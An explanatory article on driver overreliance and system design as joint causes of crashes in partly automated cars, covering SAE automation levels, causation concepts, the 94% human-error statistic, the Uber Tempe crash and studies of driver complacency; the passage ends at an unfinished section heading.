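# Driver misuse and system design as joint causes of crashes in automated cars, and the case for driver monitoring

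## What is a partly automated car, and what counts as misusing it?

A partly automated car can steer, accelerate and brake by itself for long stretches of road, but a human driver must keep watching the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Carmakers sell systems that do this under names like Autopilot (Tesla), BlueCruise (Ford) and Super Cruise (General Motors). Half of the 2025-model cars in a large American dataset had such a system, according to DataM Intelligence's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Market to Reach USD 229.00 Billion by 2035* (2026), a press release that relays figures from a data-sharing partnership between carmakers and the US government. The same partnership put the share at 34% for 2023 models in MITRE's *Market Penetration Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2024).

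The first fatal American crash of a car in this mode came in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck crossing a highway in Williston, Florida. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, has since completed six investigations of crashes with partial automation switched on, four involving Teslas and two involving Fords. The NTSB's *Partial Automation Investigations* lists them. The findings are similar. The driver was not paying attention, the car did not cope with what lay ahead, and the design had often made it easy for the driver to stop watching. Much of the argument over what caused these crashes is about which parts of the driving the car had taken over and which it had left to the driver.

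### The six levels

The usual terms for driving automation come from J3016, a standard published by the engineers' association SAE International, which sorts automation into six levels. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates cars in the United States, uses the same levels.

| Level | SAE's name | What the human has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Drive; the car may give warnings or brake in an emergency |
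| 1 | Driver assistance | Drive, with continuous help in either steering or speed |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Watch the road throughout and take over at any moment |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Take over when the car requests it |
| 4 | High driving automation | Nothing, as long as the car stays within set conditions |
| 5 | Full driving automation | Nothing, anywhere |

The levels describe how the driver and the system divide the work of driving. A higher level does not mean a safer car. In *Unsafe At Any Level*, a critique of the whole scheme, Canellas and Haga (2020) point out that the maker assigns a car's level based on what it intended the system to do, not on test results.

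### What a Level 2 car does, and what it leaves to the driver

A Level 2 system combines two older devices, adaptive cruise control and lane centring. Adaptive cruise control holds a speed the driver has set and slows the car to keep its distance from a slower vehicle in front. Lane centring steers to keep the car in the middle of its lane. In the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E, which the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes, a camera at the top of the windshield detects lane lines and objects, radar units detect other vehicles, and a detailed map supplies the shape of the road.

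The driver has to do everything else, which means noticing hazards, noticing that the automation is failing, and acting in time. According to the SAE standard, this is because a Level 2 system has only a limited ability to detect and respond to things, and cannot recognise some events at all. For example, above 65 mph, the Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving. Ford chose this because at long range the sensors may mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and braking hard for nothing on a highway is itself dangerous. The owner's manual warned of various limits but did not specifically mention this one, so a driver could read it carefully and still expect the car to slow down for a stationary vehicle ahead.

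Some Level 2 systems require drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Hands-free partial automation is also Level 2, but it lets drivers take their hands off the wheel as long as they keep their eyes on the road. Ford's BlueCruise has both modes. The hands-required mode works at up to 113 mph on any type of road with suitable lanes and markings. The hands-free mode works at up to 80 mph, and only on certain mapped highways with entrance and exit ramps, which Ford calls Blue Zones.

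A system's operating conditions are the roads, speeds, weather and traffic its maker designed it for (engineers call these its "operational design domain"). The maker can enforce these limits in software, as Ford does with its Blue Zones, or rely on the driver to respect them. Since 2017 the NTSB has been asking carmakers for safeguards that restrict these systems to their operating conditions. The NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* still listed that request as open in April 2026.

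Three other devices come up repeatedly in the crash investigations, but a car can be Level 2 without any of them.

Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when it detects an imminent collision and the driver has not reacted enough. Nearly all new vehicles up to 10,000 pounds sold in the United States now have it, according to *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body. Speed assistance finds the posted speed limit from a map or road signs. Passive versions warn a driver who exceeds the limit, and active versions stiffen the accelerator pedal or cap the car's speed. A driver monitoring system uses sensors and software to judge whether the driver is attentive, most directly with a camera aimed at the face. If the driver is inattentive, it issues alerts or slows the car.

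The 2022 Ford's BlueCruise system, which steers the car, ran even when emergency braking and the speed-limit function were switched off.

The step from Level 2 to Level 3 matters most for questions of blame. At Level 3 the driver may do something else while the car drives. When the system reaches its limits, it issues a take-over request, typically a sound and a message on the display, and the human, whom SAE calls the "fallback-ready user", has to resume driving within a reasonable time. *Simulation-based Testing of Foreseeable Misuse by the Driver* (Patel, Jung and Cakir, 2025) uses a driving simulator to model a system that, if nobody responds, keeps to its lane and then stops at the side of the road. A Level 3 system therefore has to recognise its own limits, whereas at Level 2 the driver has to recognise them and has no right to expect a warning, even if the car is heading towards something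 it has not detected.

General Motors plans to offer "eyes-off" highway driving from 2028, which would take its customers across that line. Driverless taxis are more automated still, since they need no human to step in within their operating conditions. But companies testing such vehicles often put an employee behind the wheel to watch, and that job is much like a Level 2 driver's.

### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

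Psychologists had studied that job in aircraft, ships and factories long before cars were partly automated. The standard vocabulary dates from Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997), which distinguished four ways people interact with automation.

*Use* is the voluntary act of switching automation on or off. *Misuse* is overreliance, which means trusting a machine to handle more than it can, and so failing to check it or accepting its output too readily. For example, when the automated navigation on the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) retells the case and describes misuse as inadvertent, so the term does not imply that anyone knowingly did something wrong.

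*Disuse* is the opposite failure, neglecting automation that would have helped. False alarms commonly cause it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car passes 10,000 harmless stationary objects for every stopped vehicle in its own lane, and that its sensors classify 99 objects in 100 correctly. It will then brake needlessly about a hundred times for each real emergency, and its owner will reasonably switch it off. Designers who forget how rare the real hazard is will set the alarm too sensitively. To avoid false alarms, they may instead make the system ignore some real hazards. With Ford's 65 mph cut-off, for example, the adaptive cruise control avoids reacting to falsely detected stopped cars by ignoring real ones too, and leaves those to emergency braking and the driver.

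Parasuraman and Riley use *abuse* to mean that designers automate functions, and managers introduce them, without due regard for the effect on human performance. The operator's role then becomes a by-product of the automation, made up of whatever tasks are left over. They add that abuse can promote misuse and disuse. Poor design may therefore be part of the reason an operator is careless, so the two need not be rival explanations of an accident.

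Canellas and Haga, who come to cars from research on aviation and military automation, argue something close to the claim that Level 2 driving is an abuse of automation, though they do not use the word "abuse". The SAE definition gives the car the steering and the speed and gives the human "the remainder" of the driving task, which they call a textbook case of leftover allocation. That remainder is mostly monitoring, and engineers have known since the 1950s that people cannot keep that up for long. The argument is hard to fault as a description of the driver's job, but it goes a little far as a criticism of the levels themselves. SAE says that its levels are a classification and impose no requirements, so a maker is free to build a Level 2 car that helps its driver stay alert.

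### Drifting off and looking away

Outside psychology, "misuse" usually means using a system in a way its maker forbids, such as texting while the car drives. The older, psychological sense is therefore usually called "overreliance".

The NTSB divides inattention among Level 2 drivers into two forms. One is unintentional, such as mind-wandering, which usually happens when there is too little to hold a person's attention. The other is intentional misuse, such as texting or watching videos. Intentional misuse was clear in a 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, where investigators found that the driver had been playing a game on his phone. Drunk driving is also intentional misuse, since no maker permits it, although the NTSB classes it separately as impairment.

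This distinction matters for the choice of remedy. A warning in the manual might stop a driver who is deciding whether to pick up a phone, but it can do little for one who has not noticed his attention slipping. Automation complacency, the tendency to check a machine less when it has worked well so far, goes unnoticed in this way. The two forms also overlap, because a driver who trusts the car too much is more likely to reach for the phone. The NTSB named both overreliance and misuse in a single finding on one of the 2024 Ford crashes. The two can also be hard to tell apart after a crash, because a wandering mind, unlike phone use, leaves no records. In several cases investigators could infer only that the driver had disengaged, because he did not react to a hazard that an attentive person would have had ample time to avoid.

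### Foreseeable misuse

Engineers have to decide how to handle misuse before anyone crashes, so the driver's state of mind matters less to them than whether the maker could have predicted the behaviour. The relevant international standard, ISO 21448, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns dangers caused by the system's limits or by people misunderstanding it, rather than by a broken part. Patel, Jung and Cakir report that the standard defines misuse as use that the manufacturer did not intend, and foreseeable misuse as misuse that one can anticipate from the best available knowledge of the system's design and of how drivers behave.

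*Simulation-based application of Safety of The Intended Functionality to Mitigate Foreseeable Misuse* (Patel and Jung, 2025) describes a simple case. A driver believes that the car can drive itself through heavy rain or fog, although its maker did not design it for that, and leaves the system on as the weather worsens. The sensors can no longer detect the lane markings or an object on the road. The driver still assumes that the car is in control and does nothing, and the car crashes. No component failed and nobody broke a rule on purpose. But a designer could have predicted the whole sequence and interrupted it at more than one point, for example by preventing the system from running in heavy rain, or by having it tell the driver plainly that it could no longer detect the lane.

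ISO 21448 also separates direct from indirect misuse. Direct misuse can trigger the car's hazardous behaviour, as the mistaken belief about rain does. Indirect misuse does not trigger that behaviour, but it makes the outcome worse or leaves the driver less able to prevent a crash. A driver looking at a phone does not cause the car to overlook a stopped truck, but he is less likely to notice the truck himself. The boundary is not very clear, because the examples of direct misuse include "overconfidence in system performance" and those of indirect misuse include "over-reliance on automated driving functions". It would be hard to say which of these a given driver was guilty of.

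Misuse in the ISO sense includes mistakes as well as deliberate violations. A driver can therefore break the rules by doing something the maker should have designed against. Texting at the wheel, for example, is deliberate but also highly predictable.

### Three bodies, three questions

Suppose a driver is watching a video in a Level 2 car when it hits a stationary truck. In the United States, three kinds of institution may take up the case, and each asks a different question.

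The NTSB investigates why a crash happened and how to prevent another. It names a probable cause and often contributing factors, but these are not findings of legal liability. It can recommend that carmakers, states and other federal agencies make changes, but it cannot order them to.

NHTSA asks whether every car with the same system has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, so one driver watching a video is only a piece of evidence. To gather more, NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01 requires manufacturers to report crashes above a certain severity if a Level 2 system was in use within the 30 seconds before the crash. If the agency finds a defect, it can seek a recall. After the Mountain View crash, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA evaluate whether Autopilot's limitations, the "foreseeability of driver misuse" and the ability to run the system outside its operating conditions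 posed an unreasonable risk, and that it use its enforcement powers if they did.

Courts decide who is legally responsible and, in civil cases, who pays. Foreseeability matters here too. According to Canellas and Haga, a court could hold a designer liable if, at the time of the accident, scientists already knew of a systematic relationship between accidents of that kind and a precaution the designer had not taken. In the case of the video and the truck, the precaution might be a camera that tracks where the driver is looking. A jury can also consider the driver's conduct and find both parties at fault. So the NTSB might name the driver's inattention as the probable cause, NHTSA might find no defect, and a jury might still make the manufacturer pay part of the damages, without any of the three contradicting the others.

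## How can one crash have both a human cause and a system cause?

After the Mountain View crash, Tesla said that it could only have happened if the driver was not paying attention. Canellas and Haga call this the standard reply from Tesla and Uber to fatal crashes: the car was not perfect, the driver knew that, and an attentive driver would have prevented the accident. The last claim is often true. It is often equally true that a car that detected the hazard would have prevented the accident, and both claims can be true of the same crash.

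### The but-for test

Both statements rely on the but-for test, under which a factor is a cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes this as by far the dominant test of factual causation in Anglo-American law, in both civil and criminal cases.

In the earlier example, a driver is watching a video when a Level 2 car hits a stationary truck. The crash would have been avoided if the car alone had braked for the truck or if the driver alone had looked up in time. So the car's failure to detect the truck and the driver's inattention both pass the test. Lawyers call such factors concurrent causes, each necessary for the harm but sufficient only together, and regard them as routine.

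The shares of crashes attributed to different causes can add up to more than 100%. Epidemiologists explain this with the "causal pie", in which an outcome occurs only when every slice of some pie is present. Wensink, Westendorp and Baudisch (2014), in *The causal pie model*, retell an example from the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman, who devised it. A lamp needs a bulb, a wire, a closed switch, a power grid and a power source to shine. Take away any of the five and the light goes out, so each is 100% causative and the total is 500%. Similarly, if a type of crash needs both a hazard that the car misses and a driver who is not watching, then missed hazards and inattention each account for 100% of those crashes.

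In practice, some cases need both factors and others need only one, but the shares of cases that removing each factor would prevent can still add up to more than 100%. Pearce and Greenland (2022), in *On the evolution of concepts*, imagine 35 cases of disease among people exposed to tobacco smoke and asbestos, 21 of which need both exposures. Ending only smoking would prevent 30 cases, and removing only asbestos would prevent 25. These figures add up to 55, more than the total of 35, because both include the 21 joint cases.

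A factor can also contribute to every case without explaining why some people are affected and others are not. Phenylketonuria, a metabolic disease, requires both a mutated gene and a diet containing a certain amino acid. Everyone eats the amino acid, so only the gene distinguishes people who get the disease from people who don't. Yet doctors treat the disease by changing the diet. A blind spot shared by every car of one model is like the amino acid in everyone's diet. If a carmaker compares owners who crashed with owners who did not, it will find differences only in the drivers and where they drove. It could truthfully report that inattention explains who crashed, even if a software update would have prevented every crash.

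The but-for test can miss some causes and count too many others. Suppose a car's brakes have failed and its driver is asleep. Waking the driver alone would not have prevented the crash, and neither would fixing the brakes alone, so neither factor passes the test, even though something caused the crash. The test is also too generous, since the crash would not have happened if nobody had built the road, so building the road passes. The legal philosophers Hart and Honoré therefore wanted to distinguish necessary factors that count as causes for purposes of responsibility from those that do not, as Lipton (1992) discusses in *Causation Outside the Law*. We can use the but-for test to identify changes that would have prevented a crash, but not to decide who is to blame.

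### The arithmetic of joint causes

A simple model shows how the two causes combine. All the numbers here are invented.

Crashes per million miles = hazards the car misses per million miles × chance that the driver fails to catch one

| Car and driver | Missed hazards per million miles | Chance the driver fails | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original car | 10 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Better car, less watchful driver | 2 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
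| Better car with driver monitoring | 2 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

The second car misses a fifth as many hazards as the first, yet it crashes 50% more often because its driver has relaxed too much. An improved car is safer as long as the driver's chance of failure grows by a smaller factor than the number of missed hazards shrinks. Here missed hazards fall fivefold, so the two cars would be equally safe if the driver's chance of failure rose fivefold, from 0.02 to 0.10. This calculation doesn't show whether drivers relax as automation improves, which is a question for experiments.

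The value of each remedy depends on how much of the other problem remains. From the second row's baseline of 0.3 crashes per million miles, halving the missed hazards would prevent 50% of crashes and monitoring would prevent 67%, but doing both would prevent 83%, not the sum of 117%. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) gives the general principle that the strength of a component cause depends on how common the causes it acts with are. Driver monitoring would therefore do the most good in the cars that miss the most hazards, provided that their drivers are equally inattentive. A test of monitoring in one car model does not show how many crashes it would prevent in another.

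Multiplying the two averages also assumes that the driver is no more likely to be looking away when a missed hazard turns up than at any other time. That assumption is probably wrong. Suppose a driver covers half her miles on quiet highways, where she fails to catch a hazard with probability 0.25, and half in busy roadworks, where she is alert and the figure is 0.05. Her average is 0.15, as in the second row. Now give her one of two cars, each of which misses an average of 2 hazards per million miles:

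- Car A misses 1 per million miles on quiet highways and 3 in roadworks. It crashes 0.2 times per million miles.
- Car B misses 3 on quiet highways and 1 in roadworks. It crashes 0.4 times per million miles.

The same driver crashes twice as often in Car B, although both averages are identical. In general, the crash rate equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, a measure of how far missed hazards and inattention rise and fall together. Car B's pattern is worrying and plausible. Some systems have trouble with a stopped vehicle on an open highway at high speed, as with Ford's 65 mph cut-off, and the driver may have had nothing to do for an hour before it appears. A maker that reports only how attentive its drivers are on average leaves out the most important number, which is how attentive they are when the car is about to miss something.

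### Layers of defence and loops of control

Accident investigators have to deal with many more than two factors. The best-known way of organising them comes from the British psychologist James Reason, who pictured an organisation's safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese. The holes are weaknesses, and an accident happens when they line up. Reason distinguished active failures, which are slips and violations by people in direct contact with the danger, from latent conditions, which are weaknesses that designers and managers leave in a system long before anything goes wrong. An analyst who uses his model lists every safeguard that should have stopped the accident and asks who left each hole and when.

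The crash formula above is a Swiss cheese model with two slices. The chance of a hazard getting through both is the product of the chances for each slice if the holes are independent, but that product is far too low when one decision makes holes in several slices at once.

In *Safety III*, the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson (2020) classes the Swiss cheese model with the "linear chain-of-failure" models, in which one thing breaks and leads to the next. She objects that accidents increasingly occur "even though nothing failed" (quoted in the trade magazine *Control*). The 65 mph cut-off is a good example, since it works as Ford intended.

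Her alternative, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a matter of control. Its basic unit is a constraint that somebody or something must enforce, such as "the car must not travel at speed while nobody is watching the road". An accident means that a constraint was missing or was not enforced. Lecture slides from MIT (2009) list what any controller, human or machine, must have: a goal, the ability to change the system's state, a model of the system and the ability to observe it.

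An analyst can apply that list to a Level 2 driver. She wants to avoid a crash, and she can brake. But her model of the car may be wrong, for example if she believes it will stop for a parked truck, and she cannot observe what the sensors have missed. The analyst then applies the list to the car as a controller of the driver's attention. Without a camera on her face, the car has no direct way to observe where she is looking. The analyst next considers the carmaker and the regulator, because STAMP includes the organisations that are supposed to control the design. Understanding Society's *Accident analysis and systems thinking* (2016) quotes Leveson's complaint that event-based models poorly represent management deficiencies and flaws in safety culture.

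In practice, investigators using either method will often find the same facts. Reason's method is easier to explain to a board of directors. Leveson's seems better suited to partial automation, where the usual problem is that the driver and the car each behave roughly as expected but their combination fails.

Both methods trace causes outward from the driver, and critics object that this never ends. Behind the designer is a manager, then a regulator, then the legislature that set the regulator's budget. Psych Safety's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, a summary of Leveson's original paper on STAMP, makes the same objection to event chains, where the stopping point "is a choice, and usually a convenient one". But Leveson's own levels of control have no obvious top either. Courts stop the chain with the doctrine of proximate cause, which excludes remote or freakish connections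 but has no precise definition. A reasonable rule for preventing crashes is to keep tracing causes until one reaches people who could have changed the outcome and can still change the next one.

The other half of the objection, that a long list of causes excuses the individual, is logically wrong. If the driver's inattention was necessary for the crash, it remains necessary no matter how many other necessary factors an investigator finds. But shares of damages, unlike causes, must add up to 100%, so lawyers for drivers and carmakers both have good reason to lengthen the list. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, Leveson tries to avoid this contest, writing that the most effective accident models "go beyond assigning blame" and help engineers learn about all the factors involved.

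### Does human error cause 94% of crashes?

People who argue about automated cars often say that human error causes 94% of crashes. The figure comes from NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015), a two-page note on the agency's 2005–2007 crash survey. Researchers went to the scenes of 5,470 crashes, a sample that represents about 2.2 million nationwide, and normally assigned each crash a single "critical reason". They assigned it to the driver in 94% of crashes, the vehicle in 2% and the environment in 2%. The reason was unknown in the other 2%.

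The note defines the critical reason as the immediate reason for the event that made the crash imminent, "often the last failure in the causal chain". It warns that the critical reason "is not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash", nor as an assignment of fault. The survey separately recorded other factors that made a crash more likely, and the 94% figure does not include them.

The warning is justified because each crash had only one critical reason, so the shares had to add up to 100%. Shares of causation do not have to, since a crash can have several causes. In an ordinary car, the driver controls everything until impact, so a search for the last failure will nearly always lead to the driver. Suppose a distracted driver hits a stopped car, and automatic emergency braking would have prevented the crash. The critical reason is the driver's distraction, and the missing braking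 system does not appear because nothing on the car broke.

The 2% figure for vehicles is even weaker because the researchers did not inspect the vehicles in detail. They mostly recorded what they could see from outside, such as worn tyres, and NHTSA cautions that the figures may not represent internal faults. A Maine resident still quoted both percentages to the state legislature to argue against vehicle safety inspections.

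Researchers misread the figure too. *Survey and synthesis of state of the art in driver monitoring* (Halin, Verly and Van Droogenbroeck, 2021) correctly reports that the critical reason was attributable to the driver in 94% of cases, but concludes in the next sentence that an overwhelming proportion of crashes is "thus due to human error". Streetsblog's *The 94% Solution* (2020) criticises organisations and officials, including the US Transportation Secretary, for repeating the claim despite NHTSA's warning. The NTSB has told the Senate that the large majority of road deaths "can be directly linked to human error", which is looser but invites the same conclusion.

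An older version of the claim is more careful. According to Visual Expert, a 1979 study of accident causes found that driver error *contributes* to 92.6% of accidents, so cars and roads may contribute to the same accidents. A better driver probably would have prevented most crashes, which is a good reason to help drivers pay attention. But better cars or roads might prevent more than the remaining 6%, and replacing the driver with software might not remove the other 94%, since the software will have failures of its own. A survey that ended in 2007 also cannot show how drivers behave in cars that steer themselves.

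### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, Uber's self-driving unit was testing a Volvo SUV in Tempe, Arizona, when the car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a street. Unlike a Level 2 car, it had software that did all the driving on a mapped route, and Uber employed an operator to sit behind the wheel, watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and a camera facing the operator.

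| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Nothing detected yet | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; classified as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, assumed stationary | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternates between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, assumed stationary, then moving along the next lane | Looking down |
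| 1.5 | Unknown object partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle in the car's path; too late to steer around it; holds off braking for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as the operator takes the wheel | Starts to steer |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

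The radar detected the pedestrian from about 350 feet away, so the failure was in the software. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the software changed its classification of her, it also discarded its record of where she had been. Without that history, it could not determine that she was walking steadily across the road.

The software's braking rules made things worse. The engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily, so whenever a collision seemed imminent and only hard braking could prevent it, the software waited for one second. This gave it time to check the hazard and the operator time to act, but it did not alert her when the delay began. After the delay, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision entirely. A rough calculation suggests that if the brakes had taken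 effect immediately at 1.2 seconds before the crash, even at the software's limit of 7 metres per second squared, the impact speed would have been under 20 mph.

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She was looking down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. Her longest glance, 26.5 seconds, came on the same stretch of road during an earlier lap. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its records show she had not.

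The NTSB examined whether an attentive operator would have prevented the crash. When the radar first detected Herzberg, the car was still coming out of a curve, and even a careful driver might not have been looking her way. The road straightened 3.9 seconds before impact. From then on, an attentive driver would have had a clear view under the streetlights and could have stopped in time by braking hard within 1.9 seconds. The investigators concluded that if the operator had been paying attention, she would likely have been able to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

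Uber had also removed or neglected several safeguards. It switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking while its software was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one, which let it run more cars. It had cameras facing its operators but rarely checked the footage, and investigators found no sign that anyone had looked at this operator's. In the eleven months to February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule and dismissed nine of them. Many more may have broken it, since supervisors usually checked the footage only after someone had reported a problem. The unit employed over 1,000 people but had no safety division or dedicated safety manager.

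Several of these factors pass the but-for test, some more certainly than others. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, and its emergency braking avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. Those simulations assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British research centre, got broadly similar results with a real car and a dummy. In Uber's own simulation, its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact and prevented the crash. Nobody can simulate what a second crew member would have done, but one would probably have objected at some point during the 39 minutes of television. Herzberg could have used a crosswalk 380 feet away, but the city had laid a decorative brick path across the median that looked like a place to walk, next to signs forbidding people to cross there. The city replaced the bricks with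 rocks after the crash.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system, because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. Contributing factors were Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of operators and its lack of adequate measures against automation complacency, all of which the board attributed to a poor safety culture. Other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona transportation department's insufficient oversight of testing. The board named neither the brick path nor the software as a cause. It expected an experimental system to make mistakes, so it held Uber responsible for not having enough backups in place to deal with them.

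The but-for test cannot have produced this ranking, because it only separates necessary factors from unnecessary ones. The ranking looks more like the way people ordinarily pick out a cause. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, finds good experimental support for two principles from Hart and Honoré, that people tend to single out what was abnormal and what somebody chose to do. Streaming a show while on duty, against company rules, fits both. Yet the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the actions of both the software and the operator "symptoms of a deeper problem", according to IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019). In Reason's terms, one weak safety culture had opened holes in several layers of defence.

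The recommendations follow Sumwalt's emphasis more than the ranking. The NTSB issued six, none of them to operators: two went to NHTSA, two to Arizona, one to the association of state motor vehicle administrators and one to Uber. In April 2026 the NTSB still listed both NHTSA recommendations as open with an "unacceptable response" and was waiting for Arizona to respond to its two.

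## Why do drivers stop watching a car that mostly drives itself?

A Level 2 driver has much the same job as the Uber operator in Tempe, watching a car that mostly drives itself, but is unpaid and usually unsupervised. Attention fades when little happens, people check a reliable machine less, and checking seems pointless after months without trouble. When something does go wrong, a driver who has only been watching reacts late.

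### Watching for something that almost never happens

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about factories and aircraft, but her argument closely fits a Level 2 car. Engineers automate a task because a machine does it better than a person, and then ask the person to check that the machine does it properly. Citing vigilance experiments from 1950, she wrote that even a highly motivated person can't maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. She concluded that monitoring for unlikely faults is "humanly impossible" and that an automatic alarm has to do it, which raises the question of who will notice when the alarm fails.

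Giving people a small task does not solve this. A classic method in industry was to have operators log readings, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Requiring drivers to nudge the steering wheel has the same weakness. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes a Tesla study in which some drivers soon learned to nudge the wheel on schedule while doing something else.

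Fading attention can't be the whole explanation, because many drivers look away almost at once. *Visual attention and steering wheel control* followed 16 Tesla owners on free-flowing highways to test whether their behaviour depended on how long Autopilot had been running. Immediately after they switched it on, they glanced down and at the centre console more often, and the proportion of hands-free driving rose by 32%. This was too soon for their attention to have worn out. They had presumably already decided that the car could manage, or had saved up a task for when it took over.

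### Complacency in the laboratory

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a PC in four 30-minute sessions. They did the tracking and fuel management themselves, while an automatic routine looked for malfunctions in the aircraft's systems. The routine missed some, and the subjects were supposed to catch those.

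For some subjects, the automated routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, subjects with the constant routine were substantially worse than the others at noticing the malfunctions it missed. Some of them had a routine that was consistently poor, so complacency may depend as much on how predictable the automation is as on how well it works.

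Complacency disappeared when monitoring was the subjects' only task, and they detected failures very efficiently whether or not the routine was constant. This fits poorly with Bainbridge's half-hour limit, although the sessions lasted only half an hour, and an experimenter who wants to count missed failures has to stage far more of them than a highway driver will ever meet. Most likely, people with several tasks take attention away from whatever seems to be working without their help.

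A Level 2 driver's only assigned task is to watch, as in the easier version of the experiment, but she can add a second task at any time by picking up her phone. The experiment therefore suggests that complacency and distraction reinforce each other. Steady automation frees her attention for the phone, and using the phone makes monitoring one of several tasks, which is the condition in which people miss failures.

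Making the car less dependable would be a perverse way to keep drivers watching. Bainbridge considered raising a computer's failure rate to keep its operators awake, but rejected the idea because they would stop trusting the system. She advised that automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until it is beyond control. A driver gets just as little warning from a Level 2 car that holds its lane perfectly while approaching a truck it has not detected.

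### What a month without trouble teaches

Experience usually doesn't correct a driver who trusts her car too much, because she so rarely meets a hazard the car misses. The better car in the earlier invented example misses 2 hazards per million miles. A driver who uses its automation for 6,000 miles a year would meet a missed hazard about once every 83 years. Nearly every time she looks away, nothing happens, so her experience is the same as it would be in a car that missed nothing.

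The best evidence on how drivers change comes from a series of trials with the Volvo S90, whose partial automation, Pilot Assist, requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) lent the car to ten volunteers for four weeks and filmed them. The longer the volunteers used Pilot Assist, the more likely they were to handle electronics or take both hands off the wheel. Adaptive cruise control on its own had no such effect.

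*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) then compared three groups, with 29 drivers in total. Each group drove a different version of the software because Volvo had updated it twice during the research. The table shows the percentage of highway driving time that drivers spent on "visual-manual" activities, such as using a phone or the car's controls, eating and grooming. The figures come from the preprint, *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024).

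| Group and software | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: original | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% |
| B: steadier lane centring | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| C: also stronger hands-on-wheel warnings | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% |

Groups A and B were cautious at first. In the first two weeks, they did less with their hands besides driving when the car was automated than when they drove manually, but in the next two weeks they did more. This change is consistent with learned complacency. Group C was busy with other things for about a third of its automated driving from the start.

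The trial can't show that better software made drivers more careless, because after group B the researchers also changed the training and began to recruit people who did a lot of highway driving. The training emphasised the system's limits for groups A and B, but its benefits for group C. Reagan told IIHS that the team "couldn't say for sure" that the differences came from the software. The 2025 paper suggests instead that frequent driving on roads where the system works well may have sped up the change. The different training seems at least as good an explanation.

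The rise in groups A and B is also less certain than the percentages suggest. Group B used Pilot Assist for only 0.6 hours in the second fortnight, so its 24.7% amounts to about nine minutes, most of it spent eating, grooming and the like. Group B's use of electronics fell over the same period. Some drivers tried the system warily and then gave it up, and without them the average goes up even if nobody's behaviour has changed. Reagan and colleagues think this probably exaggerated the increase in the original study.

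According to a later correction to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month as at the beginning. But in the preprint's tables, 17.4 is the ratio of group A's odds of doing so with Pilot Assist to its odds in manual driving, both in the second fortnight. Compared with the group's first fortnight with Pilot Assist, the odds rose by a factor of 9.55, and hands-free driving went from 0.5% of the time to 6.2%. Group B hardly ever drove hands-free.

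### Where drivers look

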